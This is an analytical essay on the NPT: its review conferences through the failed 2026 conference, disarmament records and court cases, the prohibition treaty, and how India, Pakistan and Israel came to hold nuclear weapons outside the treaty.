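| 1980 | No | Disarmament, above all the lack of a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | American and Soviet cooperation, with dissent on a test ban written into the text |
| 1990 | No | Mexico and others wanted a firm commitment to a test ban |
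| 1995 | No, but the members adopted the extension package | Disagreement over the record on disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | The five accepted 13 steps on disarmament |
| 2005 | No | The United States would not reaffirm the promises of 2000, and Egypt and Iran fought over the agenda |
| 2010 | Yes | The members agreed on 64 actions and a conference on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for that conference |
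| 2022 | No | Russia rejected wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

In 1980 and 1990, members disagreed over disarmament itself. The last three conferences each broke down over a regional dispute, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that reviews should not focus on such disputes, even if they can't ignore them. That is sensible advice for getting a document adopted, but Egypt regarded progress in the Middle East as part of the bargain for the 1995 extension, and Iran had just had its nuclear sites bombed by one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, so neither could be expected to treat its region as a distraction. The regional disputes may also have been convenient. Elbahtimy (2026), a nuclear policy scholar, recalls in *The Anatomy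 of a Gridlock*, an account of the 2026 conference's last day, that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) cites the 1985 conference as proof that a conference can succeed in bad times. Arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, but the superpowers chose to cooperate. The drafting also helped. The United States and Britain would not support an early test ban, so the declaration recorded that the conference, "except for certain States", deeply regretted the lack of one, and set out the dissenters' view in the next paragraph. Delegates could perhaps have dealt with Iran in the same way in 2026, though a document with many such exceptions would have little value.

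### The promises of 2000 and 2010

In 2000, seven countries calling themselves the New Agenda Coalition, among them South Africa, Mexico, Egypt and Ireland, negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states. Their main gain was the removal of the word "ultimate". The 1995 principles had called the elimination of nuclear weapons an "ultimate" goal, which the five could put off forever. Now the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish it. This was the sixth of 13 practical steps, most of them more specific.

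The steps that depended on Washington and Moscow failed first. Step seven asked them to bring the START II treaty on long-range weapons into force, negotiate a START III, and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia renounced START II the next day, and the two countries never concluded START III. A scheme for the IAEA to verify surplus weapons material in both countries never took effect either. Another step set a five-year target for a ban on producing material for bombs, which the members had already called for in 1995. It left the talks to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that also needs consensus, and they have not begun.

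On a generous reading, the five partly or temporarily carried out the steps on halting tests, cutting arsenals unilaterally and reporting to other members. By 2005 the American government no longer accepted the list of steps as the basis for a review. That was one reason the 2005 conference spent more than half its time arguing over its agenda and timetable.

The mood was better in 2010. President Barack Obama had endorsed a world without nuclear weapons, and he and President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia had signed New START a month before the conference. The members agreed on 64 actions, 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on civil nuclear energy. An early draft called for the five to begin talks by 2011 and asked the UN secretary-general to hold a conference in 2014 on a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. The five had both provisions removed and instead promised to report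 in 2014 on what they had done.

The actions on non-proliferation and civil energy went fairly well. About 100 states had an additional protocol in 2010, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and more than 140 have one now. The United States started a new IAEA fund for civil projects with a pledge of $50 million. The 22 actions on disarmament produced less. Washington and Moscow brought New START into force in 2011 and met its limits by 2018. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on a common format for their reports and published a glossary of nuclear terms, but they never began joint negotiations on reductions. The conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, due in 2012, did not take place, and the dispute over it caused the 2015 review conference to fail.

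In 2010 the members expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". That sentence required nobody to do anything, but it mattered more than most of the actions. States frustrated with the review process made it the basis of a separate campaign, which led to the prohibition treaty of 2017.

### Four weeks in New York

The 2026 conference opened on 27 April, less than three months after New START expired and two months into the war with Iran. On the first day, the American delegation led a lengthy objection to Iran becoming one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

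The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to gain time by circulating a first draft on 6 May, in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 had to wait until the last week. According to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026), delegates responded with a flood of amendments that restated their national positions. None of the three main committees agreed on a text. Viet took the full conference through his second revision paragraph by paragraph, but after two sessions delegates were still commenting on the preamble, and he moved the talks behind closed doors. Elbahtimy thinks the paragraph-by-paragraph method was at fault, because governments care about different subjects and need to make deals across them.

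Viet then cut the text by half. The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93, and the fourth, which he issued around midnight as the last day began, ran to eight pages. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) and Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, list much of what went. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
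|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks | Action "urgently" or "at an early date" | "Constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control discussions |
| American and Russian arsenals | Keep to New START's limits voluntarily | No mention |
| No first use | A call for the five to adopt it | No mention |
| The 1995 extension | Does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | No mention |
| Humanitarian consequences | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Of "nuclear war" |
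| Reducing risks | Agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including lower alert levels | Voluntary measures |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Humans must keep full control at all times | No mention |
| Reports by the five | Questions from other members in open session, in every review cycle | Discussion in a "private plenary", in the next cycle only |

The UN's summary leaves out who made these changes. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from the conference, write that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, and Chatham House gives the same account. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball also accused the five of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against the other delegations. He has spent his career campaigning for disarmament and gives no examples,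 so it is hard to know how much weight to give the accusation.

Every paragraph had to be acceptable to each of the five nuclear-weapon states, so many specific commitments would probably have been removed even without any coordination. Russia and China wanted the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, while Washington considered the two-country framework out of date. China was open to amending the paragraph on no first use, which the United States and Russia opposed. Russia objected to the sentence on human control, although the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea had all supported some version of it. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that France and Russia both disliked words such as "urgently", because they "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context".

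The unequivocal undertaking that the New Agenda Coalition won in 2000 was weakened as well. Sethi and Samudra (2026) compared the drafts in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* and found that members only recalled the undertaking, with the qualification "in accordance with Article VI". Russia also proposed replacing "total elimination" with "ultimate and complete elimination", which would have restored "ultimate", the word the coalition had removed.

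Members without nuclear weapons won on the test ban. The American delegation tried to delete support for it, but the final draft still stressed the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the ban and keep their moratoriums on testing, and praised the network of monitoring stations that detects explosions. Most members wanted this, and 38 of them had signed a joint statement on it. But most members also wanted the paragraph on New START. The difference seems to be that the other nuclear-weapon states had reasons to keep the test-ban wording. China told the conference that it supported the ban's purposes, and the day before the conference ended, even the United States joined France and Britain in endorsing better ways to detect tests of any size.

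### The paragraph on Iran

The first draft noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States opposed that sentence, and Viet replaced it with a general one that named no country. The drafts also expressed concern about Iran's failure to satisfy inspectors. At first they also supported a diplomatic solution, but by the third revision that support was gone, and a new clause stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The paragraph on Iran was the only one still in brackets in the final draft, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on.

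The clause added almost nothing to Iran's obligations under Article II, and Iran says it doesn't want nuclear weapons, so the dispute was about Iran being named. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the Americans insisted on language faulting Iran, and that Iran refused it and objected to the removal of the condemnation of the attacks. Viet had also dropped the paragraph on North Korea and a reference to the occupied Ukrainian plant at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia. Iran would therefore have been accepting criticism by name in a text that spared Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, and North Korea, which had built nuclear weapons.

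On the last afternoon, Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced a public objection, from Iran if he kept the paragraph or from the United States if he removed it. He put no text forward. He later told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was none, and that he had wanted to stay neutral. He also told the delegates that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy" and that he had made some progress towards it.

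Viet's decision spared both governments embarrassment, which is most of what a review conference can threaten them with. In 2022 Russia had to object openly and alone, but in 2026 the American delegate could say that he had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the members hostage, while Iran's delegate could blame the states that had bombed his country. Still, it is hard to fault Viet, since tabling either version would have meant choosing which government to embarrass.

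The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process, including the session on the five nuclear-weapon states' reports, as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia and China opposed it, with China arguing that the draft was a package. According to Chatham House, Iran opposed it too. The one new means of questioning the nuclear-weapon states therefore also failed.

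Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. It would also have added newer, weaker language. Because the members did not adopt it, the 2010 document is still the latest one they have all accepted, and diplomats can still quote it against the five nuclear-weapon states. That may be partly why Elbahtimy found so much indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters when the text failed.

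### What happened to the warheads

The disarmament record looks good when measured from the Cold War peak. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 by January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual count from the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Roughly half of this 83% fall had happened by 1995.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow explain only part of the worldwide fall in nuclear warheads. In 1990 the two governments had about 20,800 long-range warheads between them under START I's counting rules. New START, the last treaty in the series, allowed them a combined 3,100 deployed warheads. The difference is about 30% of the worldwide fall, but this figure is rough because the counting rules changed and none of the treaties required anyone to destroy a warhead. Much of the rest was short-range weapons,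 which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev began withdrawing in 1991 through matching announcements, and old warheads that neither country wanted any more. It is hard to identify a single reduction that a review conference caused, and the arsenals shrank fast in the years just after the 1990 conference failed.

The decline has nearly stopped, with the total falling by only 54 warheads in the year to January 2026. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports that the number deployed on missiles and at bomber bases rose from 3,912 to 4,012 over the same year. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while the nuclear powers deploy new ones faster. China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023.

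The expiry of New START left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, and at the conference both Russia and China urged Washington to consider it. The American government wants talks that include China. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference that his country had "no interest" in them, because the country with the largest arsenal should not shift its responsibilities onto others, though Russia's total is slightly larger than America's. Each of the three therefore has a reason to wait for another, and Article VI sets no deadline for any of them to act.

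### Article VI in court

Members have also tried to get judges to say what Article VI requires. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether it is ever lawful to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the Court found that this would generally be unlawful. The judges split seven to seven on a passage that left open whether it could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, and the president's casting vote decided it. They unanimously held that states have a duty to pursue in good faith, "and bring to a conclusion", negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

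Those words go beyond Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. If the Court is right, a government can't meet its duty by negotiating indefinitely. But the advisory opinion isn't binding, and the five nuclear-weapon states have continued to act as if they only had to pursue negotiations.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment from the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. The court could hear only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, because the other six states had not accepted its jurisdiction. In October 2016 it dismissed all three cases without reaching the merits, and the British case was decided by the president's casting vote after an eight-to-eight split. The majority held that no legal dispute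 had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because its criticism of the nuclear powers at international meetings had been so general that Britain could not have known it was being accused of a breach.

Since February 2017, Britain has accepted the Court's jurisdiction over claims about nuclear disarmament only if the other four nuclear-weapon states have also agreed to be sued and are taking part. Another state therefore couldn't correct the mistake just by sending Britain a letter of complaint before suing. No member can now take any of the five to the Court over Article VI without that government's consent. The Marshall Islands also sued in the United States, where an appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not enforce Article VI.

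### The prohibition treaty

The states that promoted the 2010 sentence on humanitarian consequences held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. By the end of the failed 2015 review conference, more than 100 governments had endorsed an Austrian pledge to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. They then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide to start negotiations and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

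The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took force in January 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls it the first binding instrument to ban nuclear weapons comprehensively, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). It bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use them. Its members must also help the victims of past explosions and clean up contaminated land.

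The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". The members also agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of money, but put off an international trust fund.

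The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that the treaty now has 75 parties. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers also attended the conference, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The declaration called on those nine to keep nuclear weapons under human control, a demand removed from the NPT draft in May after Russia objected. The states attending had no nuclear weapons, so none objected to this demand or could carry it out.

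The prohibition treaty's weakness is that almost all of its parties had already promised not to have nuclear weapons. No NATO member has joined. Supporters reply that the treaty works by stigmatizing the weapons, as earlier bans on landmines and cluster bombs did to some extent even among states that refused to join. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign behind the treaty, credits the conference with influencing Britain, which opened an inquiry into its test veterans the week before, and France, which widened compensation for its test victims during the conference. Both governments had faced pressure at home for years, so her claim is hard to check. Even if she is right, the conference influenced only how they treat victims, which is a much smaller concession than giving up weapons.

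The treaty seems to bother the nuclear-weapon states. During the NPT review in May, the French delegation said it could not accept a reference to it, although the draft only noted that the treaty existed. The final version kept the reference.

### Whether a failed review does harm

Some diplomats and analysts argue that a review conference does not need to produce a document. British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) says people worried about the treaty should be reassured that its obligations remain in force, inspectors keep working, and 116 members signed a joint statement on disarmament education. NTI's *Risky Business*, like Timerbaev, credits the treaty with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and no failed conference has undone that.

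The earlier failures mostly support this view. After the 1990 conference broke down, South Africa, France and China joined the treaty within two years, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later joined and gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. After the successful 2000 conference, North Korea left, and Libya turned out to have been buying equipment for a bomb. If reviews strongly affected the treaty's safety, we would expect something closer to the reverse. Failed reviews look more like a symptom of bad relations between governments than a cause of proliferation. The Iranian lawmakers who want to leave the treaty complain about the bombing of their country and hardly mention failed reviews.

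Elbahtimy calls the argument "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty depends on its members' continued acceptance, and that three failures in a row, which had never happened before, erode it. Viet called the third failure "disastrous". Nakamitsu said the nuclear-weapon states were simply wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations while the five neglected disarmament. These warnings are plausible, but the damage they describe is slow. If a country decided in 2035 to build a bomb, it would have many reasons, and nobody could say how much the events of May 2026 had contributed.

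The five nuclear-weapon states lose something more definite when a review fails. Members can agree on new collective rules, such as the stricter withdrawal terms that Germany and the European Union proposed in 2004 and 2005, only when a conference reaches consensus, and the Non-Aligned states have long declined to accept tougher inspections as a duty while the five keep their arsenals. The prospect of that loss gave the other members leverage in 2000 and 2010, when Washington still wanted an agreed document. In 2026 the American delegate told the closing session, "We may have witnessed the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process", and added that his country was ready for "the next generation of arms control". If the United States no longer needs a document, it loses very little by refusing to agree to one.

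Chatham House's analysis recommends that states without nuclear weapons keep up joint pressure between conferences, which would at least not depend on agreeing a text. They have until 2031, when the next review is due in New York. The Netherlands and several other states proposed holding it a year earlier, but only on the day before the conference closed, and the proposal did not get consensus.

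## Staying outside: India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they have no vote at its conferences and no obligations under it. The only other UN member that never joined, South Sudan, has no nuclear industry. India, Pakistan and Israel all built nuclear weapons, and SIPRI estimated that they had about 440 warheads between them at the start of 2025, more than France. They ended the upper tier's monopoly but remained outside that tier, because none had exploded a device by the cut-off date in 1967. If they joined now, they would have to disarm, as South Africa did.

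### How India refused

In October 1964, six days before China's first nuclear test, India asked the UN General Assembly to discuss the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, according to IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives by a New Delhi defence think tank. By April 1968 India had decided not to sign the resulting treaty, and its officials were working out how to say so.

India publicly objected that the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons (vertical proliferation), had no real link to disarmament, would hamper civil nuclear work in other countries, and imposed inspections only on states without weapons. M. A. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, admitted that the first objection was "purely tactical". Even Brazil and Romania, the treaty's strongest critics, had not proposed an amendment on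 vertical proliferation. Husain also thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable. He took the objection about disarmament more seriously and considered it entirely justifiable to press the nuclear powers for early steps toward it.

Husain, who had represented India at the Geneva talks, advised the government not to propose amendments, since that would imply that India might sign if they were accepted. He said the government should mention the threat from China but not dwell on it, because the nuclear powers might then offer security guarantees that removed India's reason for refusing. He also advised it not to vote against the Security Council's planned resolution on such guarantees, in case China ever did threaten India.

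The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the delegation to vote for any improvement on disarmament and then explain that it did not go far enough. He thought it "safe to predict" that none would. He also objected on principle that the treaty did nothing about the huge American and Soviet stockpiles, so signing it would suggest progress where there was none, and refusing would be a protest. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 states that abstained.

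IDSA concludes that India used idealism to cover its national interest. The notes support this up to a point, but governments often prepare arguments for decisions they have already made, and some of those arguments are true. For the other states without weapons, the more important fact is that India had stopped bargaining. By 1968 it intended not to sign, whatever changes were made to the text, while West Germany withheld its signature to get such changes.

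### The 1974 test and the suppliers' answer

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, notes that India had agreed in 1956 to use the water only for peaceful purposes. The United States had warned India in 1970 that an explosion would breach that agreement, and Canada had given a similar warning. India broke no treaty, but it kept its word to its suppliers only if the explosion was peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

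Dawn reports that Canada sold India the CIRUS reactor before IAEA safeguards existed, that the reactor was never under them, and that it later made much of the plutonium for India's weapons.

After India's nuclear test, Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but it did not criticise the test and filled the gap Canada had left, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Washington had paid so little attention to India's programme that the test took it by surprise.

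Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then authorized secret talks among the main exporters, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its seven founders were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France, which had not signed the NPT, feared that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that in 1975 the members agreed to require IAEA safeguards on a list of exports and to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The rules were voluntary, and an American official conceded that they could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

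The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and the Gulf War, which exposed Iraq's secret programme. In 1992 it agreed to sell listed items to states other than the five nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. India would not accept this, so it lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade.

India's test also hurt treaty members, because exporters responded by withholding the most sensitive technology from them as well as from outsiders, despite the promises in Article IV. French diplomats had warned that the suppliers would seem to be ganging up on some NPT states too.

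### Jaswant Singh's case for the 1998 tests

India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Singh made the comparison to apartheid famous when he defended the tests, but it was about thirty years old by then. India's delegate in Geneva had used the phrase "atomic apartheid" to describe a United States offer to sell peaceful nuclear explosions as a service while keeping the technology to itself.

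Singh's complaint about the treaty's indefinite extension was part of a longer argument. He wrote that India had spent decades proposing rules that would bind everyone: an end to testing (1954), a non-discriminatory treaty (1965), a ban on using nuclear weapons (1978) and a phased plan for eliminating them (1988). The nuclear powers turned most of these down. Meanwhile China attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan to build one, which the United States was unable or unwilling to prevent. India had shown in 1974 that it could make a bomb and had then held back for 24 years. Singh said this restraint had brought it only resentment at being discriminated against.

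According to Singh, only Africa and southern Asia lacked some form of nuclear protection by 1998. He concluded that there could not be two standards of national security, one that relied on nuclear deterrence and one that did without it. India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone. In the meantime, he said, India was in fact a nuclear-weapon state, and that status was not for others to grant. He offered to make a moratorium on testing permanent and to negotiate agreements on no first use.

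His point about China and Pakistan is strong, but he overstates it by calling China's help a flagrant violation of the NPT. China joined the treaty only in 1992, and most accounts date its gift of a bomb design to the early 1980s. It did sell Pakistan magnets for centrifuges after it joined. His argument that the test ban treaty unlawfully coerced India by naming it among the 44 states that must ratify is weaker. That clause places no duty on India and, if anything, lets it block the treaty from taking effect.

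Himal disputed the claim that India faced growing danger, pointing out that India's relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved over the previous decade. Africa's experience also weakens the argument that India needed nuclear weapons, because African states had no nuclear protector either and they negotiated a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

Singh denied that the government had tested to please voters, arguing that one small device would have been enough for that. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential, and a strong public desire for international recognition. It suggests that another government might well have tested sooner or later.

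### Resolution 1172 and the sanctions

Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which condemned both countries' tests, told them to stop developing nuclear weapons and urged them to join the NPT "without conditions". The Council also recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. It imposed no sanctions, which Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, welcomed. He called the measures that some governments had taken on their own unjustified.

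The speeches recorded in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) show how differently the lower tier understood the tests. Canada warned that if the official list of nuclear states grew to seven, others would want to join, and told the five already on it that they had to keep their end of the bargain. Gambia said that having one set of rules for some countries and another for the rest was untenable. Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates raised the subject of Israel, which the resolution did not mention. Pakistan said the five were using the resolution to seek legitimacy for their own arsenals.

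American law required sanctions on any state that tested a nuclear device, other than the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, so the United States cut off aid, military sales and government credit to India and Pakistan. Japan froze new loans, and the G8 countries held up World Bank lending except for basic needs. Congress exempted food exports from the American sanctions within two months, President Clinton eased most of the rest that autumn, and President George W. Bush lifted what remained in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

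Meanwhile Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, met Singh fourteen times. Talbott wanted India to sign the test ban, stop making material for bombs, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. India tightened its export controls and kept its moratorium on testing but did not accept the other demands. In *Engaging India*, whose first chapter Brookings (2016) has published, Talbott describes the talks as part conciliation and part contest, and concedes that Singh came closer to his objective than Talbott did to his own.

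### The American agreement and the suppliers' waiver

On 18 July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Bush wanted a strong India as a counterweight to China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. India badly needed fuel because its mines could not supply its nuclear power stations, which by 2008 were running at roughly half capacity.

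India agreed in return to separate its civil plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors. Under its March 2006 plan, it put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight out, along with its fast breeder programme.

The US Congress changed the law in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The suppliers still had to change their guidelines, which required the agreement of all 45 governments in the group. Mehr News listed Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as opponents. A first meeting in August failed, which RIA Novosti noted had left a 34-year-old ban in place. On 5 September, during the second meeting, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test. The suppliers adopted the waiver the next day.

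In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that governments may sell listed items to India's safeguarded civil plants, despite the paragraphs of its guidelines that would otherwise forbid it. It based this on India's commitments, including the moratorium on testing. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out the next day that the group had not said what would happen if India tested again. Sceptics had wanted trade to end automatically after a test. Instead, a government that thought circumstances had changed could ask for consultations, and each supplier could form its own view because the decision was "without prejudice to national positions".

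Manmohan Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the waiver the end of India's isolation from "the nuclear mainstream". The waiver let India buy uranium from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and, in 2015, Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. India got fewer reactors than either side had expected, because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, which deterred the American companies.

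India can also use more of its own uranium for weapons now that its civil reactors run on imports. No public evidence shows that it has greatly increased production, but it did not have to promise to stop. The breeder reactor it kept closed to inspectors in 2006 has now started up, as an Indian delegate told the General Assembly in October 2026 (*India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Reactors of this type can produce plutonium very suitable for bombs.

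India still lacks the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state, and it follows the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group without being a member. It applied to join in 2016. China led the opposition on the ground that India had not signed the NPT, and New Zealand, Turkey, South Africa and Austria also objected. In June 2026 India was still collecting endorsements, the latest from Slovakia (India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*).

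### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan stayed out of the treaty because India did. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to build a bomb, more than two years before India's test. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, the enrichment company of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and took them to Pakistan in the mid-1970s.

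The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant. It restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it was sending weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. From 1985, American law made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no bomb. Presidents kept certifying this even after Khan practically admitted in a 1987 interview that Pakistan had one. They stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Singh cites this episode as evidence that the treaty's sponsors enforced it only when it suited them, and the episode supports his claim.

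From 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge parts and designs to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, through workshops and front companies in several countries. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. All three customers were members of the NPT when the dealings began. Iran's first centrifuges were copies of Khan's, and American officials traced the North Korean enrichment that wrecked the Agreed Framework partly to him. The suppliers had written their rules for exports by industrial states and had not planned for a customer becoming an exporter.

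The network collapsed after American and European officials seized a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan said he had acted without the government's knowledge, and it never let foreign investigators question him.

Pakistan asked for the same agreement as India, and Bush turned it down in Islamabad in March 2006. China supplied Pakistan with reactors anyway, saying that the contracts predated China's entry into the suppliers' group in 2004. In 2016 a New York Times editorial argued that the American agreement with India had encouraged Pakistan to expand its arsenal. Mehr News reported that the scholar Christine Fair replied that Pakistan's rivalry with India was reason enough. She is probably right about the motive, but Pakistan has used India's exemption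 to justify blocking talks in Geneva since 2009 on the ban on producing material for bombs that the treaty's members had asked for in 1995. It argued that the exemption would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks.

### Israel

France sold Israel a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s and helped it build an underground plant for separating plutonium. American scientists visited in the 1960s and reported no evidence of weapons work. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. Historians have reconstructed this understanding from declassified papers.

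Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, saying only that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. This spares other governments from having to respond. American sanctions laws were not triggered, and the Security Council had no explosion to condemn. In 1981, after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, the Council called on Israel to accept safeguards on its own nuclear facilities. Israel ignored the call without penalty. The National Security Archive contrasts Kissinger's acquiescence in Israel's programme with his efforts to check Pakistan's.

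Israel's silence shuts it out of nuclear trade, because the suppliers' rules bar sales to it as they once barred sales to India. This matters little to Israel, which has no nuclear power stations. Its Arab neighbours, nearly all of which had signed the treaty by 1995, have been worse affected. They have asked for a regional zone free of nuclear weapons ever since, but have obtained only the 1995 resolution.

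### What made refusal possible

| | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for the first weapons | Plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor | Uranium enriched with copied European centrifuges | Plutonium from a French-supplied reactor |
| Main patrons | Soviet Union, later the United States | China, and the United States during the Afghan war | France, then the United States |
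| Public position | Declared in 1998 | Declared in 1998 | Neither confirms nor denies |
| Civil nuclear trade | Suppliers' waiver since 2008 | Chinese reactors, no waiver | No waiver |

India, Pakistan and Israel all relied on foreign technology. India and Israel bought their reactors before the treaty existed, when sellers asked for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and Khan took the designs for Pakistan's programme before European companies were guarding them properly. Domestic production then kept the programmes going. India mined its own uranium and learned to make its own heavy water and reactors, so the cut-off of foreign supplies after 1974 slowed its programme but did not stop it. A country starting today would face much stricter sellers.

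Patrons seem to have mattered at least as much as nuclear material. South Korea and Israel both relied on American arms and support. In 1969 the United States agreed to stop asking about Israel's plutonium plant, but in 1976 it forced South Korea to give up its own. American treatment of Pakistan changed from one decade to the next with the war in Afghanistan.

### Open to revision, or a reward for refusing

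The states outside the treaty may have kept the nuclear order open to change. Members could not amend the treaty and had given up their vote on its duration, while India got 45 governments to change a central rule of nuclear trade. The five recognized nuclear powers also had to deal with a sixth, although they had said there could not be one.

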